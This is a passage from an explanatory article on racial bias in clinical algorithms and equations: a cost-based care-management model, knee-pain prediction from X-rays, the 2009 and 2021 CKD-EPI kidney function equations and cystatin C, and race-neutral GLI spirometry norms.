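After finishing their study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company that made the algorithm. The company repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, about 75 times as many as in the hospital study, and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

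The researchers and the company then retrained the algorithm with the same sample, inputs and training process but a new label, an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test favoured the new label, because it counted chronic conditions and the label partly measured health. Nobody trained the same model on small and large samples, but the result does rule out one unusual hospital or a shortage of patients as the source of the bias.

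The *Science* article did not name the product, but Government Technology identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro in a report on a letter that two New York regulators sent to the company on 25 October 2019. The regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had found its cost model to be "highly predictive of cost". This was correct but did not answer the objection, because the bias arose from predicting cost accurately.

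*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a paper on how health researchers choose their variables, argues that a conventional test of validity would have supported the company by approving cost as a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use. The industry's own evaluation had the same limit. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

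### Fewer inputs, more high-need patients

Some developers have only cost data to learn from. Using the public version of the hospital data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that such developers could still do better by giving the model fewer inputs. Both of their models predicted future cost. The complex one had 150 inputs, covering patients' current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The simple one had only the 128 inputs that described current health.

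They then ranked patients by each model's predictions and counted how many of the top-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simple model identified more of these high-need patients whatever the size of the programme, and it also selected more Black patients. Their theorem describes this situation. A patient who lives near a good hospital may spend more every year than an equally sick patient elsewhere, and a cost model that uses her past spending will rank her higher.

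The comparison does not show which of the 22 omitted inputs caused the harm. Unlike the commercial algorithm, the complex model used race, so a company that removed only past costs from its model might see a smaller improvement.

To protect patients' privacy, Obermeyer and colleagues released artificial records in place of the real ones. They made them with synthpop, a program that generates patients whose characteristics are related in approximately the same way as in the original data. Strong relationships, such as the one between past and future spending, should be preserved, but unusual combinations of illness and cost may not be. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the exact number of patients found. The same caution applies to the AEquity test, but not to the three-label experiment or the company's replication, both of which used real records.

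### Replacing doctors' grades with patients' reported pain

Two members of the care-management team, working with other researchers, later applied the same approach to knee pain, where the suspect measure was a doctor's judgement. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago based on White British patients. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Many researchers had concluded that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress, but the grade could also have been missing something inside the knee.

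To find out, the researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They used 25,049 observations of knees from 2,877 people in a large American study of arthritis, and tested the network on 1,295 other people. In the test group, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. The gap was still 9.7 points among knees with the same radiologist's grade, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among knees with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%.

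The researchers also removed every Black patient from the training data, retrained the network, and compared it with networks trained on equally large samples that included Black patients. The radiologists' grade accounted for about a tenth of the racial gap in pain. The network trained without Black patients accounted for about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade. The networks trained on diverse samples accounted for more than two-fifths, an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers found similar results when they removed people with low incomes or without college degrees.

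Diversity mattered a great deal here, as it can when the label is right but a group is missing from the sample. If the label had been the radiologist's grade, the network would have learned from more X-rays of Black patients how radiologists grade Black patients' knees. The researchers did not train a network on the grades alone, so that prediction rests on the mathematics rather than their experiment.

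It also means they were comparing a network with human graders, and the network might have had an advantage unrelated to its label. For example, its scores may have been finer than the graders' five-point scale. The researchers sorted the scores into five categories of the same sizes as the grades, and the network still accounted for more of the gap than the grades did.

A concern that is harder to rule out is that the network may have recognized race from the X-rays and predicted more pain for Black patients whatever the state of their knees. It was not only doing this, because its scores predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did even among patients of the same race. But some of the 43% could still have come from recognizing race. A network trained without Black patients could not have learned this shortcut, so the result from the less diverse sample is safer evidence that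 the grades miss something, although the effect was smaller.

The choice of measure could affect who is offered knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that offers surgery to people with severe pain and severe arthritis. When they used the network's score instead of the grade, and counted the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they did not observe surgeons' decisions. They also did not show that the additional patients would benefit. Pain reflects what patients feel better than the grade does, but a surgeon needs to know how much of that pain an operation would relieve.

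### Why a count of illnesses is also a proxy

Even the best of the three care-management labels counts only diagnosed conditions, so the objection that Coots and colleagues raised to recorded diabetes diagnoses applies here too. Black patients in the hospital data made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), which gave doctors fewer chances to notice an illness. If that led to missed diagnoses, the true difference in illness was larger than 26.3%, and the model trained on chronic conditions still underestimated Black patients' needs. The direction of the error is uncertain, though, because Black patients also had more emergency visits and hospital stays, which produce diagnoses too.

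The blood tests and blood pressure readings offer some protection against this problem, because they show the same pattern as the diagnoses and do not rely on a doctor's judgement. However, they exist only for patients who were tested. A simple count of conditions also treats mild high blood pressure and heart failure as equal.

A more basic difficulty, which Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge, is that the sickest patients may not be the ones the programme helps most. Finding the patients who would benefit most requires estimating the programme's causal effect, and health systems avoid this by assuming that benefit rises with need. A nurse might do far more for a patient with two untreated conditions than for one with five that are well controlled, but a model trained to count conditions would rank the patient with five higher.

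Care management, as the paper describes it, mainly prevents sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home tends to go up. That gives some reason to prefer avoidable cost as the label, which produced a top group that was 21.0% Black instead of 26.7%. The hospital data cannot show which of the two labels is closer to the right one. That would take a trial that enrolled patients at random and recorded who improved. Following only the enrolled patients would not be enough, because people chosen after an unusually bad year tend to do better in the next one anyway.

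These objections weaken the case for any particular replacement label, but they do not justify using total cost. Training on total cost was worse than training on chronic conditions for identifying the patients with the greatest need, as measured by recorded illness. Among patients with equal cost-based scores, Black patients also had worse blood test results.

### Cost labels in 2025 and 2026

Cost labels are still in use. Coots and colleagues (2025) call predicting future expenses "a common strategy" for choosing care-management patients. *Finding the Right Five Percent* (Bacaj, 2026) recommends grouping insurance claims by disease and using machine learning to predict cost more accurately, so that projected cost can serve as "a practical proxy for clinical severity". Bacaj is an executive at Conifer Health Solutions, which runs care-management programmes, and her division serves more than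 250 organisations. Her approach would improve the inputs and the method but keep cost as the label.

Bacaj defends the choice by noting that expected cost correlates strongly with the complexity of a patient's condition. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that cost and need were highly correlated, but they still found bias. HFMA's *Finding the right 5%*, an undated article from an association of healthcare finance managers, likewise calls projected cost "one of the most practical indicators" of complexity. Its argument and wording are so close to Bacaj's that the two should probably count as one piece of evidence.

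Academic work on these tools also continues to use cost. Kitchen (2026), in *Improving Models to Predict Care Utilization Using Machine Learning*, tested methods for the Johns Hopkins ACG System, a widely used set of risk categories whose software includes models of expected cost. The data covered 350,463 members of Johns Hopkins health plans, and one of the two labels was whether a patient's bills would fall in the top 5% the following year. The best machine-learning method reached an AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for logistic regression. Kitchen describes high cost and hospital admission as measures of care use that are also informative about clinical risk in general. Nearly half the patients' records lacked race or ethnicity, so the 2019 comparison would be hard to repeat on these data.

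None of these sources counts how many programmes use cost labels, so they show that the practice survives but not how common it is.

California's *Welfare and Institutions Code* sets rules for algorithms that assess risk among members of Medi-Cal, the state's insurance programme for people with low incomes. The algorithms must reduce racial and other biases by considering how ill people are relative to the care they use, along with risk factors "beyond cost and historical utilization". The state must also report the measures that its algorithm uses. DHCS's *PHM Policy Guide* (2025), from the state's health care department, describes a new statewide data service, Medi-Cal Connect, that will support this scoring. The law addresses what an algorithm takes into account, and it does not clearly forbid a model that adds information about disease but still predicts cost. The algorithm that Obermeyer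 and colleagues studied already had patients' diagnoses among its inputs.

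## Refitting the kidney function equation without race

In care management, changing the label helped because the label was the problem. The kidney function equation had a sound label, directly measured filtration, but a flawed input, the blood marker creatinine. In 2021 its developers refitted it to the same data without race. This shifted the errors to different patients and widened the gap in error between Black and other patients. Using a different marker, cystatin C, nearly closed the gap.

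### How creatinine indicates filtration

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors scale it to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres and report it in ml/min/1.73 m², often shortened to ml/min. *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* (2025), from the US government's kidney institute (NIDDK), gives average estimates of 116 for people in their twenties and 75 for those aged 70 or over. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when the rate stays below 60 for at least three months.

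To measure GFR directly, staff inject a substance that the kidneys filter out, such as iohexol, and track how quickly it leaves the blood. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (Lamb, Barratt and colleagues, 2026), this took four hours per patient, and the length of the appointment was a major reason people declined to take part. Routine care needs a faster method because kidney function is tested so often. In east Kent, for example, laboratories run about 1.3 creatinine tests per resident each year.

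Muscles release creatinine at a fairly steady rate, and the kidneys remove it. When the blood level is stable, removal equals production, and removal is roughly the GFR multiplied by the concentration in the blood. Therefore

creatinine concentration ≈ creatinine production / GFR

A high creatinine reading can mean slow filtration or high production. If two people have the same GFR and one produces 10% more creatinine, that person's reading will be about 10% higher and their kidneys will look worse. People with more muscle produce more creatinine. Eating meat or fish also raises the reading temporarily, so Lamb's team asked participants to avoid both on the morning of the test. In someone who has lost muscle, for example through amputation or advanced cancer, a low reading can hide kidney disease.

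### The 2009 and 2021 equations

The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group, developed both equations. In each case it ran a regression of the logarithm of measured GFR on the logarithm of creatinine, age and sex, and in 2009 also on race. Because the regression used logarithms, the terms multiply:

eGFR = *m* × min(*S*/*k*, 1)^*a* × max(*S*/*k*, 1)^*b* × *c*^age × *f* × *r*

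*S* is creatinine in mg/dl, and min and max are the smaller and larger of the two numbers in brackets. If creatinine is above *k*, the first bracket equals 1 and only the second affects the result. The factor *f* applies to women and *r* to Black patients.

| Constant | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | 141 | 142 |
| *k* | 0.7 for women, 0.9 for men | 0.7 for women, 0.9 for men |
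| *a* | −0.329 for women, −0.411 for men | −0.241 for women, −0.302 for men |
| *b* | −1.209 | −1.200 |
| *c* | 0.9929 | 0.9938 |
| *f* | 1.018 | 1.012 |
| *r* | 1.159 | none |

Consider a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.4 mg/dl. Without the race factor, the 2009 equation gives

141 × (3.4/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^60 = 18.4

If his record says that he is Black, the laboratory multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 21.4. The 2021 equation gives the same result whatever his race:

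142 × (3.4/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^60 = 19.8

In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a donor kidney when GFR is 20 or lower. Under the 2009 equation, this man would qualify if he were recorded as White but not if he were recorded as Black. Under the 2021 equation, he qualifies either way.

The revision also affects patients who are not Black. For a man of 60, the 2009 equation gives an estimate of 20 at a creatinine level of 3.18 if he is not Black and 3.59 if he is. The 2021 equation gives that estimate at 3.38 regardless of race. Black men can therefore qualify at a lower creatinine level than before, while other men qualify only at a higher one.

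These figures are only estimates of the man's GFR. Specialists commonly judge an equation by the percentage of its estimates that fall within 30% of the measured value, and regard 80–90% as acceptable for many purposes. An estimate of 19.8 is within 30% if the measured value is between about 15 and 28, a much wider range than his three estimates span.

### The same data without race

The CKD-EPI group refitted its 2009 equation using the original data, which covered 8,254 participants from 10 studies, 31.5% of them Black. It kept the same mathematical form and left out only race. It then tested the new equation on 4,050 people from 12 other studies, 579 of whom were Black.

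The group also tested a cruder change that some hospitals had already made. Those hospitals kept the 2009 equation but stopped applying the race factor, so every patient received the value for a non-Black person.

The table shows the median error of each equation in the test data, in ml/min. The error is the measured GFR minus the estimate, so a positive number means the estimate was too low and the patient's kidneys looked worse than they were. The last two columns give the percentage of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

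| Equation | Error, Black | Error, non-Black | Difference | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | −3.7 | −0.5 | −3.2 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Creatinine, race factor deleted | 7.1 | −0.5 | 7.6 | 86.4 | 89.5 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 | −3.9 | 7.6 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| Cystatin C (2012) | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
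| Both markers, without race (2021) | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3.0 | 90.5 | 90.8 |

Refitting the equation without race raised the differential bias from 3.2 to 7.6 and reversed its direction. Relative to other patients, the 2009 equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, while the 2021 equation makes them look sicker. NIDDK, which funded the research, acknowledges that the new creatinine equation may increase differential bias but considers the errors small enough for routine decisions.

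The 2009 equation had no bias in either group in its development data, but its race factor was too large for the Black participants in the test data. Sampling may be part of the reason. Only 11% of the Black participants in the development data had diabetes, compared with 37% of the other participants, and 3% were prospective kidney donors, compared with 17%. A more typical sample of Black Americans might have produced a more accurate factor, but the equation would still have needed one, because an equation that uses creatinine and leaves out race has a different bias in each group.

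Errors in the label do not seem to explain the gap between the groups. Studies measure GFR with different substances and procedures, so the CKD-EPI group adjusted the test data for these differences and repeated the comparison. After the adjustment, the 2009 equation had no bias for Black participants and underestimated GFR for everyone else, but the gap did not change.

The refit made the equation fairer on one measure, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value. This share was 4.4 percentage points lower for Black participants than for others under the 2009 equation, and about equal under the 2021 equation. The gap closed partly because the measure accepts estimates from 0.7 to 1.3 times the measured value, which in proportional terms leaves more room for low estimates than for high ones. The refit lowered estimates for Black participants and raised them for everyone else,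 so it raised the share for the first group and lowered it for the second, even though the two groups' typical errors were now almost equal in size.

### Changing the share of Black participants

The earlier mathematics implies that reweighting such a sample would move error between the groups without changing the difference between them. The CKD-EPI group tested this by varying the total weight of Black participants in the development data from 0 to 100% and refitting the race-free equation each time. The bias within each group changed with the weight, but the difference in bias between the groups did not.

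The second and third rows of the table show the same pattern in the separate test data. Deleting the race factor leaves an equation that suits non-Black patients, since its other terms describe how their creatinine relates to GFR, and nearly all the error falls on Black patients. Refitting raises everyone's estimate by about 3.5, which halves the underestimate for Black patients and creates an overestimate of similar size for the rest. The difference between the two groups' errors is 7.6 in both rows.

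By the simple formula given earlier, a 31.5% share of Black participants and a gap of 7.6 should raise estimates by only about 2.4, which is less than the actual shift. The formula assumes that the share is the same at every level of the inputs, but here it varied. Black people made up 48% of the participants with a measured GFR of 60 to 89, the range that includes the average person in the test data, and 11% of those at 90 or above. Refitting moves the estimates further toward the values for Black participants where Black participants are more common.

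Because the results depended on the sample mix, the CKD-EPI researchers concluded that including diverse populations is important when developing equations. This is partly right, since a sample with no Black participants would have left Black patients with all of the error. But no mix would have made an equation without race accurate for both Black and non-Black patients, so removing race meant choosing how to divide creatinine's error between them.

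The American task force that recommended the 2021 equation made this choice openly. Its report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (2021), favours the refit partly because its potential harms "do not disproportionately affect any one group". Other reasons it gives are that the development data were diverse and that every laboratory could adopt the equation at once.

According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, without separate values for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of the population in Europe. This keeps the estimates accurate for the majority, but if the American figures held in Europe, it would leave a small minority with an error of about 7 ml/min.

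An error in either direction can harm a patient. A low estimate may bring earlier diagnosis and treatment, but it can also lead doctors to withhold a drug or reduce its dose. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a simulation based on 340 Black patients in early cancer-drug trials. With the race factor deleted from the 2009 equation, 61% to 163% more patients would be ineligible for a drug or need a different dose, depending on the drug. The refit would have had a smaller effect, since it lowers Black patients' estimates by less.

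The CKD-EPI group also used national health survey data to project how many American adults each equation would classify as having chronic kidney disease. The refit counted about 620,000 more Black adults than the 2009 equation and about 3.15 million fewer non-Black adults. The equation with both markers and no race term counted about 140,000 fewer Black adults than the 2009 equation. Most of the apparent increase in kidney disease among Black Americans therefore came from relying on creatinine alone.

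### Why body measurements did not replace race

If race stands in for something that affects creatinine, developers could try to measure that instead. The usual candidate is muscle mass. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate*, a review of the measure's history and uses, describes race, age, sex, weight and height as surrogates for muscle mass.

Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*. They used data on 1,248 American adults with kidney disease, 458 of them Black, whose GFR had been measured directly. The participants came from a cohort designed to represent American kidney patients, with target shares for Black and Hispanic people, women and people with diabetes. If an unrepresentative sample had caused the race difference, the difference should have shrunk or disappeared in this cohort.

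The difference was smaller but still substantial. At the same age, sex and measured GFR, Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine in their blood than non-Black participants. An equation that raises creatinine to the power −1.2, as the CKD-EPI equations do, would therefore underestimate their GFR by about 11%, and the estimate would have to be multiplied by about 1.13 to correct it. When Hsu's team fitted a race term, it raised the estimate by 12.8%, almost exactly the correction needed.

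The researchers then added other measurements to see how far the race term would fall. These included height, the amount of creatinine in participants' urine over 24 hours, and two results from a test that sends a weak electrical current through the body, one of which estimates fat-free mass. The best combination reduced the race term from 12.8% to 8.7%, so muscle and body size accounted for about a third of the difference at most. Few clinics collect all of these measurements.

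Hsu's team also found little support for two other explanations. The kidneys add a little creatinine to the urine beyond what they filter, but the team found no racial difference in this amount. Black participants reported eating slightly less protein, which would tend to lower their creatinine. The team did not measure how much creatinine leaves through the gut.

When the researchers replaced the race term with each person's percentage of African ancestry, the estimates for Black participants were equally accurate. This comparison had little power to separate genes from anything else that differs by race, because the two variables were almost interchangeable in this sample. The median share of African ancestry was 82.6% among Black participants and 0.2% among the rest. Raj Mehta, a family doctor who reviewed the study for NephJC, an online journal club for kidney specialists, still took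 the result as strong evidence against a genetic cause, since ancestry should have predicted creatinine better than race if genes were responsible.

Mehta's other criticism, that the researchers adjusted only for biological measurements, is stronger. Work, income and food traditions can all affect diet and muscle, and the researchers had data on the cohort's education and income. Including social data might have helped explain the remaining 8.7%, but it would not necessarily have given laboratories a better equation, because a correction for income would also be right only on average.

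### Changing the marker

Cystatin C is a small protein that cells throughout the body produce and the kidneys filter from the blood. Its level depends much less on muscle and diet than creatinine's does. In Hsu's sample, cystatin C levels differed by 0.03% between Black and other participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR, with a confidence interval from about −2% to 2%.

The researchers developed equations on 844 of the participants and tested them on the other 404. The patients and the label were the same for each equation, so comparing the equations isolates the effect of the marker. With creatinine, age and sex, the median estimate was 3.99 too low for Black participants and 0.92 too high for the rest. With cystatin C, age and sex, it was too low by 0.33 for Black participants and 0.29 for the rest. Adding race to the cystatin C equation did not meaningfully improve it.

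The cystatin C equation was also about as accurate for individuals as the creatinine equation with race. Among Black participants, 41% of its estimates were within 10% of the measured value, compared with 42% for creatinine with race and 31% for creatinine without race. The loss of accuracy from removing race does not appear in the more common measure, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value, which was 86% for creatinine with or without race.

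Hsu and colleagues concluded that laboratories that want to stop using race should use cystatin C rather than simply delete race from creatinine equations. The CKD-EPI results also favour cystatin C, but the comparison is less direct because the group developed its cystatin C equations on a different sample, with 5,352 participants. The equation based on cystatin C alone had a differential bias of only 0.8, which could be due to chance.

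The CKD-EPI equation that combines creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate than cystatin C alone in both groups, with about 90% of its estimates within 30% of the measured value. Mehta recommends avoiding creatinine equations altogether, which would give up this gain in accuracy. Smoking, steroid drugs and some other factors affect cystatin C, but the errors they cause partly cancel those of creatinine when an equation uses both.

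Keeping creatinine alongside cystatin C leaves a differential bias of 3.0, less than half the gap under the refitted creatinine equation, because creatinine has less influence on the combined estimate. Its exponent at high levels changes from −1.200 to −0.544, so a reading that is 10.7% too high lowers the estimate by about 5% instead of 11%. A clinic that cares most about individual accuracy would use both markers, but one that cares most about treating the two groups equally could use cystatin C alone.

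### The race factor in other countries

The difference in creatinine between Black people and others varies by country. In *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required for Estimating Glomerular Filtration*, Rocha, Garcia and colleagues (2020) measured GFR in 100 kidney patients at a Brazilian university hospital. They classified 61 as African Brazilian, including 34 people of mixed race.

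The African Brazilian patients had an average measured GFR of 49.8. The 2009 equation gave an average of 50.4 without the American race factor and 58.4 with it. The factor also reduced the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value from 75.4% to 67.2%. This is a difference of only five patients, but the rise in the average estimate is too large to attribute to chance. In an earlier survey of 1,303 residents of the same city, the team had found no difference in creatinine among people who described themselves as white, brown or black.

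Rocha and colleagues also describe a study of 302 African Europeans, whose creatinine was 8% higher than that of white Europeans with the same measured GFR and similar bodies, so the American race factor overcorrected. They also report that the 2009 equation performed better without the factor among 494 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ivory Coast.

A local sample helped Brazilian doctors learn that they should not apply a correction developed in the United States, which they could not have learned from any amount of American data. The variation between populations is also evidence against treating the race factor as a biological constant, although it doesn't identify the cause. The populations differ in ancestry, diet, work and income, and researchers in Brazil assigned race by looking at the patient, whereas participants in most American studies reported their own.

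Cystatin C seems to vary less between populations. A European consortium developed a cystatin C equation that uses the same scaling for every race and both sexes. *Cystatin C Based Equation to Estimate GFR* reports that this equation improved on commonly used ones in samples from Europe, the United States and Africa.

### Accuracy across studies, and a fault in the second marker

*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 studies with 44,721 participants. Six of the studies compared Black and non-Black people. On average, creatinine equations gave estimates that were 2.1 too low for Black participants and 1.3 too low for non-Black participants. With cystatin C alone, the average error was within 0.5 of zero for both groups.

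The small average error for creatinine is misleading because the analysis pooled equations with and without race. Among Black participants, the individual results ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low, and errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The result for cystatin C is more informative, but it overlaps with the evidence above because the pool includes the CKD-EPI and Hsu data. In one of the pooled studies, of older adults in the community, cystatin C overestimated Black participants' GFR by 4.7, so the marker does not perform equally well everywhere.

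The large total also provides little evidence about Black patients, because three-quarters of the participants came from a single study at the Mayo Clinic, where 2.5% of the patients were Black.

Yan and colleagues argue that the debate over race has distracted from a bigger problem, the imprecision of all the creatinine equations for individuals. In studies of transplant patients or people with conditions such as obesity, average errors ranged from 19 ml/min too high to 16 ml/min too low. A race factor of 15.9% changes an estimate of 60 ml/min by less than 10. Race may therefore matter less for one patient than the other errors in a creatinine-based estimate, but across a population, a systematic difference between groups still puts more patients from one group over a treatment threshold.

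Lamb and colleagues tested the equations on 1,167 adults with moderate kidney disease at six centres in England. With the 2009 creatinine equation, 90.2% of estimates fell within 30% of the measured value, compared with 88.0% for the 2021 refit. Equations combining creatinine with cystatin C reached 94.9%, with or without a race term. The refit's slightly worse result would be expected from the American data, since 87% of the participants were white.

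Only 60 participants were Black, so the study could not determine which equation suits Black patients in England. The refitted creatinine equation was less accurate for them than for white participants, but the team found no such difference for any equation that included cystatin C. Removing the race factor from the 2009 equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy for Black participants, but a study with so few of them could easily have missed a real reduction.

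A cystatin C test costs about £3.80, compared with £0.43 for creatinine. It can also be inaccurate. Lamb's team discovered during the study that their commercial test read about 12% too high, which made kidney function look worse than it was in every group. With these readings, only 72.5% of estimates from the CKD-EPI cystatin C equation were within 30% of the measured value.

The researchers ran 106 of their samples on another manufacturer's machine, worked out how the two sets of readings were related, and used this to correct every participant's results. After the correction, the share of estimates within 30% rose to 89.5%. Recruiting more patients and testing them on the original machine would have repeated the error. Most hospital laboratories cannot make this kind of correction, so how well cystatin C works in practice will depend partly on whether manufacturers calibrate their tests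 to the same standard.

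## Equations for lung function and for birth after caesarean

Kidney researchers can check an equation against directly measured filtration, but lung specialists have no such standard for how much air a healthy person should be able to breathe out. They use the average of people they consider healthy, so the choice of those people is part of the target. In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, replaced its separate norms for racial groups with one norm fitted to the same data, which changed the definition of normal. The American calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean, revised in 2021, has a related problem because it was fitted to births whose outcomes depended on the care women received.

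### How litres become a diagnosis

In spirometry, a patient takes a full breath and blows it out as hard and as long as possible. The total volume blown out is the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume in the first second is the FEV1. If the FEV1 is a small share of the FVC, the airways are probably obstructed, as in asthma. If the FVC is low, the lungs may be restricted, or unable to fill properly. Doctors confirm restriction by measuring total lung capacity, which includes the air a person cannot breathe out.

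Percent predicted is the patient's result divided by the value from the reference equation, and many doctors treat anything under 80% as abnormal. Quanjer, Stanojevic and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-ethnic reference values for spirometry for the 3–95 year age range*, advise against a fixed percentage because healthy people's results vary more at some ages than at others. They prefer a lower limit of normal, usually the 5th percentile of the healthy reference group, so one healthy person in twenty falls below it. About one healthy person in ten falls below the limit on at least one of FEV1, FVC and their ratio.

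Quanjer's team produced the GLI's 2012 equations from 74,187 healthy non-smokers in 26 countries. They sorted them into four groups, which they called Caucasian, African American, North East Asian and South East Asian. At the same age and height, the expected FVC was lower for African Americans than for Caucasians, by 15.5% in men and 14.4% in women.

For a 55-year-old man who is 175 cm tall, the Caucasian equation predicts an FVC of 4.66 litres, while the African American norm is about 3.94 litres. If he breathes out 3.5 litres, he is at 75% of the first value and 89% of the second, so under the 80% rule his recorded race determines whether he is classified as having impaired lungs.

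### How a separate norm can hide harm

Quanjer and colleagues attribute the differences between groups to body build, socio-economic conditions, growing up at altitude and possibly other environmental factors. Separate norms would allow a fair comparison if body build explained the whole difference, but if poverty or polluted air explains part of it, they classify the resulting damage as normal.

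Suppose that unharmed people of a certain age and height have an average FVC of 4.6 litres, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The lower limit of normal, set at the 5th percentile, is then 3.61 litres. Another group would have had the same lung function, but pollution has reduced each member's FVC by 0.4 litres. About 16% of this group fall below the unharmed group's limit. If researchers instead compute a separate limit from a perfectly representative sample of the harmed group, they get 3.21 litres, and only 5% of the group are classed as abnormal. That share would be 5% however much damage the pollution had done, because the limit falls with the average. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the lower limit more precise.

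If half of the 0.4 litres came from body build and half from pollution, the right limit would be 3.41 litres, and about 9.5% of the group would fall below it. The separate norm would then miss some of the damage, and the shared norm would label some healthy people as ill. Spirometry results alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

Restricting the sample to healthy people does not solve this. Researchers exclude smokers and people with symptoms, but someone who grew up breathing dirty air can have smaller lungs without having symptoms.

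Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues (2023), in *A race-neutral approach to the interpretation of lung function measurements*, tested whether body build explains the differences in lung function between racial groups, using data on 6,984 participants in an American health survey. Adding sitting height, which separates trunk length from leg length, made the equations slightly more precise but did not explain the differences. Sitting height is a poor guide to the width or depth of the chest, so body build may still matter. Quanjer's team cites a finding that points to environment: people of Indian descent born and raised in the United States had larger lung volumes for their age and height than people born and raised in India.

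The 1974 study of asbestos workers that helped put race corrections into spirometers considered social and economic causes for racial differences in lung function. According to Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, the 1974 researchers thought such causes might be unimportant because so many studies had found a large difference between the groups. But repeated findings show only that the difference exists. If the groups lived in unequal conditions in every study, every study would find a difference even if those conditions caused it.

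### One norm from the same people

Bowerman's team fitted new equations to the 2012 data without race as a variable. Caucasians made up 77.4% of the sample and African Americans 4.8%, so an ordinary fit would have produced a norm close to the Caucasian one. The team therefore weighted each person by the inverse of their group's share, which gave the four groups equal influence overall. Each African American counted about 16 times as much as each Caucasian.

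The kidney researchers also varied the weight of Black participants, but measured filtration stayed the same, so they could see the error move from one group to another. By contrast, the norm for lung function is itself an average, so changing the weights changes what counts as healthy. For the 55-year-old man, averaging the 2012 norms in proportion to the men in the sample gives about 4.56 litres, and averaging them equally gives about 4.29. His 3.5 litres is 77% of the first and 82% of the second. These figures are rough because the GLI refitted the whole equation, but they show that a choice about sampling can determine whether he counts as ill.

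No statistical rule makes four equal parts the right mixture. Weighting by the population of the world, or of the patient's country, would give a different norm. The four groups also leave out much of the world. Quanjer and colleagues could not assign their data from India and Pakistan to any group, and they had almost no data from sub-Saharan Africa. They also had to leave out 63,031 French records because French law forbids recording ethnicity. An ordinary fit without race could have used those records, but the weights required a race for every person.

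Boas, Tan and Ren (2025), in *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*, point out that "race-neutral" describes how a doctor uses the equation, without choosing a race for the patient. The equation itself blends data from racial groups. Its limits of normal are also wider, as Bowerman's team reports, because they cover variation between groups as well as within them.

### Who changes category

In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023) applied both sets of equations to 8,431 patients tested at one American medical centre, 2,722 of them Black and 5,709 White. The table gives the percentage of patients with each finding. "Nonspecific" means a low FEV1 or FVC with neither obstruction nor a low total lung capacity.

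| Finding | Black, 2012 equations | Black, race-neutral | White, 2012 equations | White, race-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 26.8% | 37.5% | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| Nonspecific impairment | 3.2% | 6.5% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Obstruction | 19.9% | 19.5% | 23.9% | 25.1% |

Diagnoses of obstruction hardly changed because they depend on the ratio of FEV1 to FVC. The 2012 norms for African Americans lowered both predicted volumes by almost the same percentage, so their ratio stayed nearly the same. If changes in severity are included, the new equations altered the interpretation for 30.1% of Black patients and 23.7% of White patients.

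Moffett and colleagues conclude that the race-specific equations may have hidden impairments in Black patients. They may be right, but the table cannot establish it, because moving a limit always changes how many people fall below it. The restriction figures also depend on the norm for total lung capacity, which must be low too for a patient to count as restricted. The GLI derived that norm from data on White people alone. A norm that included other groups would probably have been lower, and fewer Black patients would have counted as restricted.

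That second norm can have a large effect of its own. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports results from a laboratory in a safety-net health system, which treats many patients with little money or no insurance. When the laboratory replaced an older equation for total lung capacity with the GLI equation, 34.2% of Black patients' tests changed from normal to abnormal, compared with 5.4% of White patients'. *From Recommendation to Reality*, an editorial on the switch, warns doctors about this inconsistency. It adds that most clinicians in a survey supported the race-neutral equations, but only half could correctly answer two questions about how the equations would change results.

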